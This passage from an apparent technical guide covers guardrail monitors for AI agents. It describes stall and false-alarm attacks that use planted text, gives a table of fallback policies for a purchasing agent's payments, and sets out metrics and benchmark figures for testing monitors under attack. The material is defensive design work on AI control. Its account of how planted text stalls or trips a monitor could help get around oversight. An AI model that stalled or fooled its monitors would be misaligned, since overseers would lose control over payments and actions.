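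Retrying works best when something has changed, so after a false alarm the agent can revise its proposal. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail explains why it blocked an action and the agent proposes another. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Guardian Agent Bench* that guardrails with this kind of feedback rescued 19.9% of runs that would otherwise have failed, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Those guardrails mostly caught ordinary mistakes, such as a missing customer number.

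With LeanGuard, agents that received an explanation later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of their blocked actions, compared with 5.5% for agents told only that the call hadn't run. Most blocked actions stayed blocked, including some that were rightly blocked.

After a stall, the software should isolate the document or switch to fixed rules before it retries. It also must not repeat an action that may already have taken effect. LeanGuard records each call before sending it. If the result is unknown, it treats the call as possibly complete and doesn't retry it automatically. This could prevent a second payment after a crash.

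The agent could also keep working under tighter limits, as US trains do when their automatic braking fails. Suppose the company lets it place unchecked repeat orders of up to €100 each and €500 a day in total. A thief who stalls the monitor can then take at most €500 a day. If a manager has to renew this permission every morning, they will notice that the monitor is still failing. These limits reduce the harm from a stall but don't correct false alarms.

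### The purchasing agent

The company could combine these measures as follows:

| Action | If the monitor is suspicious | If the monitor gives no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's page | Skip the page and look for another source | Read it, but don't let later orders or payments run unchecked |
| Draft an order | Save the draft and show a clerk the monitor's reason | Save the draft, but don't send it |
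| Pay a known supplier | Recheck without the suspect document. Pay only if the monitor and the fixed rules both approve, otherwise hold for a clerk | Pay if the fixed rules approve, otherwise hold for a clerk |
| Pay a new supplier | Hold until a manager confirms the account by phone | Retry once without the suspect document, then hold for a manager |

The fixed rules for a known supplier would require an approved bank account that hasn't changed recently and an unpaid invoice that matches the order and the delivery record. The agent must not be able to edit any of the records these rules rely on. A manager who calls to confirm a new account should get the phone number from somewhere other than the invoice.

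Suppose the company makes 50 payments a day and the fixed rules approve 40 of them. If a saboteur stalls every check, the clerk has to release the other 10, which costs €20 at €2 each. Blocking every unchecked payment would cost €100. A thief with a false invoice for a new account gains nothing from the stall. To get paid as a known supplier, the thief would need an approved account, a matching order and a delivery record, which probably means help from an insider.

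False alarms remain the weaker point. If removing one document doesn't clear a false alarm, the blocked payment goes to the clerk, even if the fixed rules would have approved it. The company could let the fixed rules approve small blocked payments, but this would also let through some small thefts that the monitor had correctly blocked.

### What to measure before deployment

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that tests on fixed examples, such as recorded actions, may not reveal the real tradeoff between false blocks and missed harm, because an agent changes what it proposes after a block. It also finds that a threshold set only on harmless data doesn't carry over to an attack. The company should therefore test the agent and monitor together, with planted text in the documents.

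| What to measure | How to measure it | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked under attack | Plant text meant to set off or stall the monitor, and count the harmless actions that it stops | 34 of 55 actions blocked, in the fail-closed test by Zhou and colleagues |
| Slowest verdicts | Record the longest times and the number of timeouts, with heavy traffic and with planted text | 730.8 seconds for one check under attack, also from Zhou and colleagues |
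| Recovery time | Time how long the agent takes to return to normal work after the attack starts, and again after someone removes the text | Apparently none |
| Spurious trips | Set a maximum before testing, and change the design if the system exceeds it | A false-block rate below 1% in production, reported by Pal and colleagues |

Existing benchmarks cover only parts of this. In Naik and colleagues' benchmark, 182 of the 580 scenarios add problems such as planted instructions, error messages or very long tool results. These problems test whether the agent copes, and none is designed to set off or delay the guardrail. DTap and the Tool-Guard tests count completed tasks, which shows how much a defence reduces task completion but not how many harmless actions it blocked.

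Average response times don't show the slow verdicts that matter in a stall attack. Pal and colleagues report their guardrail's response times at different traffic levels. At 50 requests per second, half the checks took no more than about 25 milliseconds and 90% no more than 61, but the slowest 1% took over 104, above the 100-millisecond goal. Like Claude Code's quick filter, the guardrail outputs a single token. But it checks only customers' messages and the agent's final replies, not the tool calls in between, and the timing test included no attack.

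Recovery time should include the time people spend reviewing held actions. If an attack leaves 300 payments on hold and a clerk can review 40 a day, clearing them takes more than seven working days, even if the monitor recovers within a minute.

The company should set separate limits on spurious trips for normal operation and for an attack. Suppose it accepts one wrongly blocked payment in 200 during normal operation. A test of 100 harmless payments would be too small, because a monitor that wrongly blocks 1 in 50 would still have about a 13% chance of raising no false alarms. If the monitor raised none in 600 independent harmless payments, the company could be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 200. A test of the attack limit covers only the planted text it used, so the company should repeat it with new text whenever it changes the monitor.
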